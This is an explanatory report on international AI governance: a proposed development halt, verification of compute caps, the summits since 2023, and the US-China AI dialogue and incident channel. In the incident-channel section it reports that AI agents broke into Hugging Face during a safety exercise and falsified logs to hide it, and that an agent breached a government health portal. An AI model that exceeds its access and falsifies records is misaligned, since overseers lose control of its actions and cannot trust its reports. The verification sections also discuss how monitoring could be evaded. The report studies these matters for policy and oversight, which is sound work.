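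Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in 2024 that the United States should win a commanding lead and then use it to negotiate an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues object that even if China did not attack first, it might refuse the terms afterwards. The United States would then have to disarm or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. Pursuing an agreement this way would risk most of the dangers that the agreement is meant to prevent.

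### The case against restraint

A halt would give up large benefits even if everyone complied. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that, without an agreement to slow down, AI could probably deliver a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. Some of that progress would save lives. MIRI's exceptions for narrow systems would preserve some of the benefits, but nobody knows how much of the total depends on more capable general models.

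Scher and colleagues answer that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. This is a good reason to make large sacrifices, but it does not by itself justify a halt, which might not remove the whole risk and could create others. If cheating meant that a halt reduced the risk only from 10 to 8 per cent, it would be hard to justify enforcement that carried a 3 per cent chance of nuclear war.

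Cheating on a moratorium would favour the least scrupulous developers, since a secret project would face fewer competitors and its makers would already have shown that they were willing to take risks. Rendall and colleagues expect cheating to become easier, as better algorithms eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, whatever governments do about data centres. They think that joint research on AI safety might succeed even if attempts to restrict AI fail. Scher and colleagues would respond that this is why they want to restrict research into better algorithms. Restrictions can probably slow such research much more easily than they can stop it, so a moratorium is most valuable if safety researchers can make good use of a limited time.

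Sarah Kreps makes a different argument for speed in the RAND collection. She thinks that the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, when governments are unsure what their rivals can do, and that a faster and more transparent race could shorten it. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that competition already makes companies cut corners on safety, and that the consequences will get worse as AI becomes more capable. Kreps's argument is a reasonable objection to a slowdown that nobody can verify, which would prolong the uncertainty. It is weaker against a halt with inspections, which would show each side what the other was doing.

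Many American opponents of a halt worry mainly about who would benefit. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictatorship with superintelligence could make its rule permanent, and he also expects an American lead to buy time for safety. Rendall and colleagues share that fear but, like Katzke and Futerman, see the same danger in an American monopoly. They add that the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment, so it might not use a lead to improve safety.

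These replies do not remove the concern. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up the American lead, and that governments could abuse its powers to monitor chips and researchers. They argue that having no treaty would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people could end up in control of superintelligence. Someone who trusts the inspections can accept this, because China would have to stop too, but anyone who expects China to cheat will see the treaty as a way for democracies to disarm themselves. Just as some people in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red", Hendrycks and colleagues warn, officials who fear falling behind might accept a chance of more than 10 per cent of losing control of AI.

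The table compares the main proposals.

| Proposal | Threshold | Members needed | Enforcement | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10²⁴ operations for a new model, plus limits on research | The United States and China first, then nearly every country | Inspections, sanctions and, as a last resort, attacks | A member gives 12 months' notice and gives up its large chip clusters; the ban ends only if the United States and China agree |
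| *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence and certain dangerous abilities | All countries | National laws and international oversight | After about 20 years |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence | Not specified | Not specified | Broad scientific agreement and strong public support |
| Mutual Assured AI Malfunction | An aggressive attempt at dominance through AI | None, but rivals must be capable of sabotage | Sabotage, up to attacks on data centres | None, since there is no agreement to leave |
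| AI cartel | Military AI that others cannot tell from civilian AI | Leading states and companies | Loss of access to markets | Not specified |

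## Technical studies of verification

Suppose the United States and China agreed to the cap in MIRI's draft treaty, which bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Inspectors would need to know how many AI chips each country has, where they are and what they have been computing. Some of the tools for this are in daily commercial use, and others exist only as proposals.

### What an inspector would check

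Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, divide the job into four tasks:

1. Confirm that each declared training run happened as described.
2. Test whether the run and the resulting model obeyed the rules.
3. Check that the declared data centres did no other large job.
4. Check that nobody has a large hidden data centre, or thousands of chips scattered over smaller sites.

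A cheat needs only one gap, so the system is about as strong as the weakest of its four parts. If inspectors would catch 97 per cent of false declarations but only 40 per cent of hidden data centres, a sensible cheat would build a hidden data centre.

The working paper covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months, which is well above the treaty's cap. By the draft's figures, 16 Nvidia H100 chips perform 10²² operations in a week. At that rate, 2,000 of them would perform about 10²⁵ in two months, ten times the cap, and 1,000 would exceed the cap in 11 days. Many of the methods below would therefore work better with a higher cap. Baker and colleagues warn that methods based on sampling and approximation may be unable to distinguish a small violation from statistical noise.

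### Counting chips

The best place to start counting advanced chips is the factory, because few plants can make them. A registry would give each chip an identity number and record every sale and move until the chip was destroyed, much as the IAEA accounts for nuclear material. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 such mechanisms by how close they are to use, and thinks a registry needs engineering work but no new science.

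A registry records where the owner says a chip is. To check this, a trusted server can send the chip a coded question and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, or 3,000 kilometres there and back. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the location. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software version of this check would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The more cautious *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from CSET at Georgetown University, calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". It says that physical inspectors should follow up suspicious results and that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

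Smuggling indicates roughly how many chips can go missing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Fewer than one in 600 of those chips could break the treaty's cap in under two weeks.

In the United States, the Chip Security Act may soon require companies to track advanced chips sold abroad, or at least keep an inventory of them. In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to put the Act in the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The claim that tracking is infeasible now looks weak. The chip industry's trade association called tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in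 March, but a sponsor of the Act says Nvidia told him privately that it could be done, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). At the end of November, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking software.

The committee's March text lists "periodic" audits as one acceptable method. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. The act would also give China no information about chips in American data centres, and give the United States none about chips made in China. A treaty would need a registry that covered both sets of chips.

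### Finding data centres

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts methods by the access they require. A country can use satellites and spies without anyone's permission, but inspectors need the consent of the country they visit. Other methods depend on special rules for chips.

Large data centres use a lot of electricity and give off heat that infrared cameras can detect. But a training run near the treaty's cap may not stand out. Ansari cites figures for BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train, a little over half the cap. The training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of only 150 kilowatts. Inspectors also cannot tell from electricity use alone whether a data centre is training an AI model or simulating the climate. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

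Inspectors can visit data centres with existing technology, though they cannot be at every site at once. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that visits can often substitute for technical tools that do not exist yet. Relying on visits makes an early agreement more feasible, but only if governments accept more intrusion than they might have to later.

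Hidden sites are harder to inspect because inspectors have to know where to go. Somebody who works at one might tell them its location. If each person who knows about a secret project has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one reports it is 95 per cent with 300 insiders and about 10 per cent with ten. These figures are optimistic, because real insiders are not independent: a government can choose loyal staff and frighten all of them at once. Still, a large secret training run would be risky for the country behind it.

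### Checking what the chips did

Inspectors of a declared data centre have to establish what its chips computed. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes using records kept during training. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers it learns. The developer would also keep a record of the run, including the training data and settings. Later, an inspector would choose some chips at random, retrieve their snapshots, and ask the developer to show which run each came from.

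A computer that both sides trust tests the developer's answer by repeating short, randomly chosen stretches of the training. If the results match, the record is probably genuine. The inspector can then add up the operations in the whole run and compare the total with the cap. A snapshot that fits no declared run is evidence of a secret run.

Random sampling keeps the work manageable. If 1 per cent of snapshots come from an illegal run, checking 300 snapshots at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of these, however many chips there are in total. The weakness is that a developer might be able to forge a record that passes the test. Shavit left it to future research to find a method that is both efficient and provably secure.

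A more direct approach is for the chip to count its own operations. H100s already have counters that could help, but these are meant for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Other designs put a separate processor in a sealed case to monitor the chip, or make the chip nearly useless unless an authority renews its licence. Licences would enforce the cap as well as verify it, but they would also let the issuer shut down another country's AI industry, which few governments would accept.

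Inspectors could instead attach devices to the chips a country already has. Power sensors, for example, can show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing. Imagine that 1,000 H100s run at full power for 60 days, but the declared work should have taken 45. The unexplained 15 days are enough for about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is more than the cap. An inspector whose estimates could be wrong by 25 per cent would not notice the discrepancy.

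Network taps, which copy data from the cables, give more detail. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting them on every cable that carries information into or out of a data centre. The taps compute a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal what the data were. The inspector keeps the hashes and can later ask for a sample of the original data. The owner cannot substitute more innocent data, because the hash would not match. The taps do not help with undeclared data centres, a problem "fully outside" the paper's scope.

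### Checking without seeing the secrets

An inspector must be able to test the original data without seeing it, because it would include model weights and customers' messages. One technique is confidential computing, in which a chip runs an agreed program on encrypted data and releases only the result. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic, in which each side inspected the code and then ran it on data that the others could not see. This also keeps the inspector's test secret, which matters because a test for knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer that saw the questions could train its model to pass.

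Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial secrets but would not rely on it against the American or Chinese government. According to Baker and colleagues, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of it in 2024 alone. Makers cannot always repair a flaw in a finished chip, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) suggests that rival governments combine simple monitoring devices in ordinary data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have checked. The devices would record hashes, and the separate centre would run the tests. According to the study, detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons would probably be much harder to agree on.

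Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for MIRI, goes further with a design meant to work without any chip that both sides trust. Three small groups of computers sit in a sealed area of the inspected data centre. The inspected country trusts one group, the inspecting country another and a third party the last. Each group receives the same data and runs the same test, and no result leaves the area unless all three agree. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, might eventually replace this equipment but are still too slow.

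Cankaya also doubts that a total count of operations would be enough to catch secret development, and wants inspectors to be able to identify every individual job. That would make the system useful for many rules besides a compute cap, but it would require screening millions of jobs a day. If a software bug or faulty chip caused even one check in a million to go wrong, the system would produce a false accusation of cheating about once a day. The two countries would need a procedure for investigating alarms before monitoring began, because a country that cheated could otherwise dismiss real evidence as a malfunction.

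### Combining imperfect checks

Baker and colleagues group the methods into six layers, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks.

| Layer | What it would contribute | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of each job | The clearest view of what chips do | Existing chips are probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Samples of data passing between chips | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment |
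| Power and other sensors | An estimate of the total computing done | Can be added to existing chips | Needs trusted computers to analyse the results |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Needs no new technology | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Comparison of what different staff say | Needs no new technology | People may lie successfully |
| Intelligence agencies | Evidence from spies and intercepted messages | A country can act alone | Others cannot easily check the evidence |

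Several mediocre checks can make a good verification system if they fail for different reasons. If three checks each miss 30 per cent of violations and their failures are independent, all three miss the same violation only 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

But if one trick defeats all three checks, a cheat who knows it escapes every time. If the chance that the cheat knows such a trick is 10 per cent, the chance of escape is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.027, or about 12.4 per cent. Adding a fourth check that also misses 30 per cent of violations reduces this to 10.7 per cent if the same trick defeats it, and to 3.7 per cent if the trick does not affect it.

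Hiding a data centre is the most obvious way to evade several checks at once. Taps and sensors installed only at declared sites would not detect it, however good they were, but a whistleblower or a spy might. This is a strong reason to fund both technical and human methods, even if the human ones seem crude. For the same reason, Cankaya wants the three groups of computers to come from different suppliers and share as little code as possible.

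### How soon the tools could be ready

Ansari's ratings put the tools that would help most with a treaty furthest from use.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records, power meters, trade data, physical inspections |
| Needs engineering | Chip registries, location checks by software |
| Needs research | Chips that reliably count their own operations, proofs of training, remote shut-off |
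| Speculative | Large runs that start only with several governments' digital keys |

Ansari cites an estimate that chips with built-in controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If chipmakers had started in April 2026, the chips would become widespread sometime between late 2031 and 2034. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips without the controls. The ratings are based on published papers, not tests, so they could be too high or too low.

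Devices added to existing chips could be much quicker to deploy. Cankaya aims to install them within weeks or months, for less than 10 per cent of the cost of the hardware they monitor and ideally less than 1 per cent, but nobody has yet built such a system. Harack expects a robust system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo describes two projects under way in 2026. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with repeated computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes. Tests with attackers are more informative because many methods work well only when nobody tries to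 defeat them. For example, Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from data such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against people who disguise their work.

Both projects are far smaller than a frontier data centre, and neither involves rival governments inspecting each other. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could currently get around the technical layers. An agreement signed today would depend mostly on inspectors, informants and intelligence agencies.

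### What a compute cap would miss

A fixed cap would stop being effective even with perfect measurement, because training keeps getting more efficient. Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone can block a particular capability indefinitely. They see verification mainly as a way to watch the most advanced systems, so that governments have time to prepare defences before others can build similar ones. Limits on chip production and on experiments with new training methods could extend that time, but with considerable drawbacks.

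Developers may also stop needing large data centres. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on computers on different continents, connected by the ordinary internet. These models are far from the frontier, and nobody knows whether the method can produce frontier models. If it can, satellites and power meters will be much less useful for verification, and chip registries will matter more.

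A developer can also improve an existing model by training it further, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute, or by letting it compute for longer before it answers. A cap on new training runs covers neither method. Network taps could in principle monitor how people use models, which is one reason Cankaya wants to record every job.

The research that MIRI's draft would restrict is even harder to monitor if it needs little compute. It might use too few chips and too little electricity for anyone to notice, and a handful of researchers would be unlikely to include an informant. Baker and colleagues leave small-scale computing out of their study, partly because checking it could require intruding on consumers' computers. The same tools would therefore work much better for verifying a limit on the largest training runs than for verifying a ban on research.

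## What governments have agreed since 2023

International agreements on AI have so far needed little verification because they require little of governments. Most are declarations in which governments promise to study a risk, attend a meeting or share information. A Council of Europe convention that opened for signature in September 2024 is legally binding, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit how capable a system may be. The number of governments that signed an agreement is therefore less informative than what they agreed to do and whether they did it.

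### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The governments attending agreed in a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Three more summits followed.

| Summit | Who signed the main statement | Main promise |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | To study the risks of frontier AI together |
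| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | To work out when a model's risks become severe |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | To make AI open, inclusive and sustainable |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | To cooperate voluntarily on spreading AI's benefits |

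The Seoul promise came closest to setting a limit. Ministers agreed to develop proposals for risk thresholds before the Paris summit. These thresholds would have given regulators in different countries a common way to decide which models were too dangerous, but the Paris summit adopted none.

Safety was one topic among several at the later summits in France and India. France called its meeting the AI Action Summit, and US Vice President JD Vance said there that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit. One of its seven working groups was on "safe and trusted AI", and the others covered subjects such as skills, science and economic growth.

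The agenda changed partly because the host sets it, and France and India had different priorities from Britain. But governments' interests had also shifted. The London think tank Chatham House describes how the EU moved from safety towards competitiveness, under pressure from industry and for fear of an American backlash. The British government promised to regulate AI and then concentrated on attracting American investment. Many poorer countries would rather secure chips and data than write strict rules for a technology they have to import.

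The summit statements gained signatories as their focus moved away from catastrophic risk. The United States and China signed both the Bletchley Park statement and the later New Delhi statement, but the later one was mainly about access and growth, so it is poor evidence that the two countries had moved closer on safety.

### Shared tests and shared science

The summits' most practical result is a group of government institutes that test AI models. Britain and the United States announced theirs around the time of the Bletchley meeting. At a meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched an international network of these institutes that did not include China.

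In the network's first joint test, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 model for academic knowledge, command of several languages and a tendency to invent facts. A later exercise tested AI agents for problems such as leaking private information. These exercises are also partly tests of the institutes' own methods, because small differences in how two institutes set up the questions can give them different results from the same model. Until the institutes can agree on a measurement, their governments cannot apply a common threshold.

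Membership does not let an institute force a company to hand over a model. Anyone could download Llama 3.1, so the first test did not need Meta's permission. Chatham House notes that regulators mostly rely on developers to report on themselves or grant access voluntarily. Britain committed £100 million to its institute over two years, which Chatham House estimates is less than the major private laboratories spend in a week.

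Governments have also moved away from the word "safety". Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, and the network dropped the word from its name in December. The new names show what governments want to be associated with, but the institutes can still do much the same tests.

Governments have also set up two scientific assessments. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the Bletchley summit. About 30 countries, including China, nominated experts to advise on the first full edition, published in January 2025. A second edition followed in February 2026. The report summarises the evidence and makes no policy recommendations.

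A UN General Assembly resolution created a similar body in August 2025, the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel and the dialogue deal only with non-military AI. The United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026.

Chatham House thinks that these UN bodies can signal a willingness to talk, but that the UN lacks the speed and technical capacity to keep up with AI and cannot overrule its members. Consensus decisions also tend to produce weak texts, because everyone has to accept them. This matters less for a scientific panel than for a regulator, because a panel can help simply by narrowing the uncertainty about where the danger begins. It will not do so if it can only report that experts disagree.

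In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang presented a proposed World AI Cooperation Organization as a way to coordinate rules and give poorer countries better access to AI. His proposal did not require members to limit training or admit inspectors. It amounts to an offer to share AI's benefits, which could attract many countries that the leading companies have ignored.

The United States is unlikely to be one of them. After the September 2026 summit in Washington, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman repeated that the UN should have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Two months later, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A body without the United States could still help its members use AI, but it would have no authority over most of the leading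 developers.

### The first talks between Washington and Beijing

China and the United States have also talked directly. Fudan University traces these talks to November 2023, when Presidents Biden and Xi met near San Francisco. Xi and his foreign minister then seemed serious about setting up an emergency channel for AI, according to the Los Angeles Times.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the large American delegation arrived with high hopes but was soon disappointed. The Chinese officials treated the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

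The two sides had also sent different kinds of officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that a Foreign Ministry department responsible for North America led the Chinese team, with support from technical ministries, while the National Security Council and the State Department led the American team. In the newsletter's view, China wanted the talks partly to steady the whole relationship, while the Americans treated them as a matter of security and technology.

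In November 2024, in Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was narrow, since it still allowed AI in the warning systems that inform that decision and provided for no inspections. It also fails Greenwood's test, unless one side secretly wanted a machine to decide. Sullivan values it mainly as proof that the two countries could agree on something about AI. He urged the incoming Trump team to continue but found little interest.

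The official talks then lapsed for more than two years. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) calls this lapse remarkable given the pace of AI development.

### The talks resume

In spring 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. The Los Angeles Times reported that alarm about the model in Washington and Beijing led to quiet discussions before Trump visited Beijing in May. On 19 May China's Foreign Ministry confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

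Mythos probably succeeded where the Geneva delegation had failed because Chinese officials found it harder to dismiss a working system that could attack banks and hospitals than a hypothetical one that escapes human control. Players in RAND's crisis exercises also turned towards cooperation when they saw AI itself as the threat.

China may also have been willing to talk because it was behind in AI. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, says that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", and that leaders of Chinese laboratories complained about their lack of compute. He advises American negotiators to be wary, because in earlier talks on other subjects China pleaded weakness and won concessions. Fear of AI and fear of losing would each have given Chinese officials a reason to talk, so their willingness to do so does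 not show which mattered more.

The dialogue began in September. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, Vice Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, held the first session during trade talks in New York and Washington. Xi's state visit followed at once, and both governments announced the results. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical:

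| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Emergency contact | A channel for SI incidents | A channel for AI incidents |

Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. China's Foreign Ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but kept its own. The difference is harmless as long as both sides remember that Trump's term covers all AI. Otherwise, they could limit a channel to superintelligence as researchers define it, which would exclude every incident so far.

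Neither statement obliges anyone to change how they develop AI. After the summit, Trump said explicitly that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he also claimed a lead of at least a year and said that a leader does not open up its technology to its rival.

As in Stafford and Trager's model, a country that feels safe in its lead has little reason to share anything. Yet Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, believes the same confidence gives Trump more freedom to approve talks. Both can be true, since a country gives up much less by talking than by slowing down. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China is close enough to believe it can still catch up. He thinks the September results may be near the limit of what the relationship allows.

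Chatham House gives reasons to expect such a limit. It argues that the United States sees no need for an international agreement to constrain companies it could regulate at home, and that China cannot accept inspectors with access to confidential model weights and training methods. An incident channel does not require the United States to accept international constraints on its companies or China to admit inspectors.

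Bessent gave more detail on the plans on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, saying that the two countries were setting up a direct channel for prompt warnings about serious incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". Sharing test methods could make safety work cheaper for both countries, but each government could still ignore the results.

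### What an incident channel needs

VOA reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche observes that if such an agent got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

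A government must know what has happened before it can give a warning. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Companies would also have to report quickly, because a government may have only hours to decide whether it is under attack. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, but gives them 15 days to report most others, which would be too late for that decision.

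Reporting affects both whether anyone makes the call and whether the other side believes it. In an invented example, China initially sees a 30 per cent chance that the intrusion is deliberate. It assumes that the US government would always report an accident it knew about, and would falsely claim an accident after half of deliberate attacks. If American officials learn of 90 per cent of accidents, a call lowers China's estimate of an attack from 30 to about 19 per cent. If they learn of only 30 per cent, a call raises the estimate to about 42 per cent, because the US government would always know about its own attack but usually not about a company's accident. Weak reporting at home could therefore lead the other side to doubt an honest warning.

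The two countries also need a common threshold. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Chan expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would produce earlier warnings than Chan's, but so many more that officials might stop paying attention. With Chan's, some warnings would come after the damage. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count. The September statements leave this open.

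Wu also asks who should be at each end of the channel. Triolo suggests technical staff, either in the existing safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. Melanie Sisson of Brookings adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. The dialogue is currently part of the trade talks led by He and Bessent. That gives it senior sponsors, but neither they nor their trade negotiators are the right people to interpret an agent's logs at short notice. The arrangement also means that a tariff dispute could interrupt the dialogue.

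A useful warning may reveal a company's weak security or a model's hidden abilities. Triolo says that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. This is a small version of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security, and it is a reason for the two sides to agree in advance on a few facts to exchange, such as which systems an agent has entered and how to shut it out.

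### The chip rules and the Shenzhen meeting

On 16 November, three days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that exporters now need licences to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt. The rule took effect on the day of the meeting. China's Commerce Ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures.

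Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule while he was leading the dialogue on AI, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. In principle, an official with both jobs could offer chips in exchange for safety measures. But Chinese officials who already suspected a trap may have seen his two roles as confirmation.

The American case for export controls is that a lead in AI protects the country. Bessent argues that a lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says people are using in cyberattacks. But China continues to resent the controls, which dominated the Geneva talks. Designs such as O'Keefe's and Belfield's would reward countries with chips for accepting safety rules, but Trump has offered no such exchange. He told Fox News that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips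 in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. China would then get the chips by waiting, whether or not it accepted safety rules.

The controls may also give the United States somewhat less bargaining power than they once did. Bessent says that China has ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips it can buy under licence, because it is trying to build its own. But he thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. If so, access to better American chips would still be valuable to China, and the United States has time to offer it in exchange for concessions.

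Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for more communication and coordination to guard against the technology's safety risks and keep it under human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. The account does not mention the incident channel, and the White House had not published its own account when news organisations reported on the meeting.

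Bessent described a more specific result the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would go further than the promise in Peru because it covers conventional forces as well as nuclear ones. But it rests on one participant's description, and Xi's published words are much more general. "Major" and "involved" also need definitions, since an officer with ten seconds to approve a machine's plan would count as involved. Other countries also couldn't check whether an officer had taken part.

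Trump's remarks were inconsistent. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate regulation for safety, but his speech to the regional summit rejected anything that could control or restrain the technology, as Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports. On 20 November he said that the two countries could create safeguards together, and also that "Whoever wins SI wins". Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks that the United States wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its advantage. His reading fits most of the remarks. That aim allows for warnings and shared test methods, but not for pacing development.

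### The November exchange and the G20

The next round of the US-China AI dialogue was due by the end of November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, gave the date as the 27th and said officials were preparing for it within the trade talks. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as planned. These reports do not establish that the officials met or settled how the channel would work. In the Caixin article, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. An agreement on that would be the first between them to put a duty on developers.

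Nobody can observe how 2026 would have gone without these talks. If no AI accident ever leads to a crisis between the two countries, the channel may have prevented one, or there may never have been one to prevent. The institutes and summits are hard to judge for the same reason, since a company that fixes a flaw after a joint test might have found it anyway. Mythos alarmed officials before they began to talk, so any caution they have shown since may come from that alarm rather than from the dialogue. If one side sent a warning through the channel and the other called off a response because of it, that would be much better evidence than another communiqué.

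The G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, with new technologies on the agenda. Trump expects China to send someone but has not said whom, according to Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026). The US-China trade truce runs out on 10 January, and the Democrats, who won both chambers of Congress in November, have signalled they will press for stricter chip controls. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, expects relations to become more confrontational once the new Congress meets, so a hotline would probably be easier to set up before then.

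## What AI companies have agreed and done

AI companies can slow development without waiting for governments to act, and several have promised to do so in some circumstances. Such a promise matters most when keeping it would mean losing revenue or falling behind competitors.

### Early promises

OpenAI made the most radical promise. In its 2018 charter, it committed to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with good values that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, OpenAI promised to have no enmity towards a careful rival. But it kept the right to judge whether a rival was careful enough and close enough, and the promise, unlike the Windfall Clause, is not a binding contract. By 2026 several rivals were near the frontier and said they cared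 about safety, and OpenAI was still competing with all of them.

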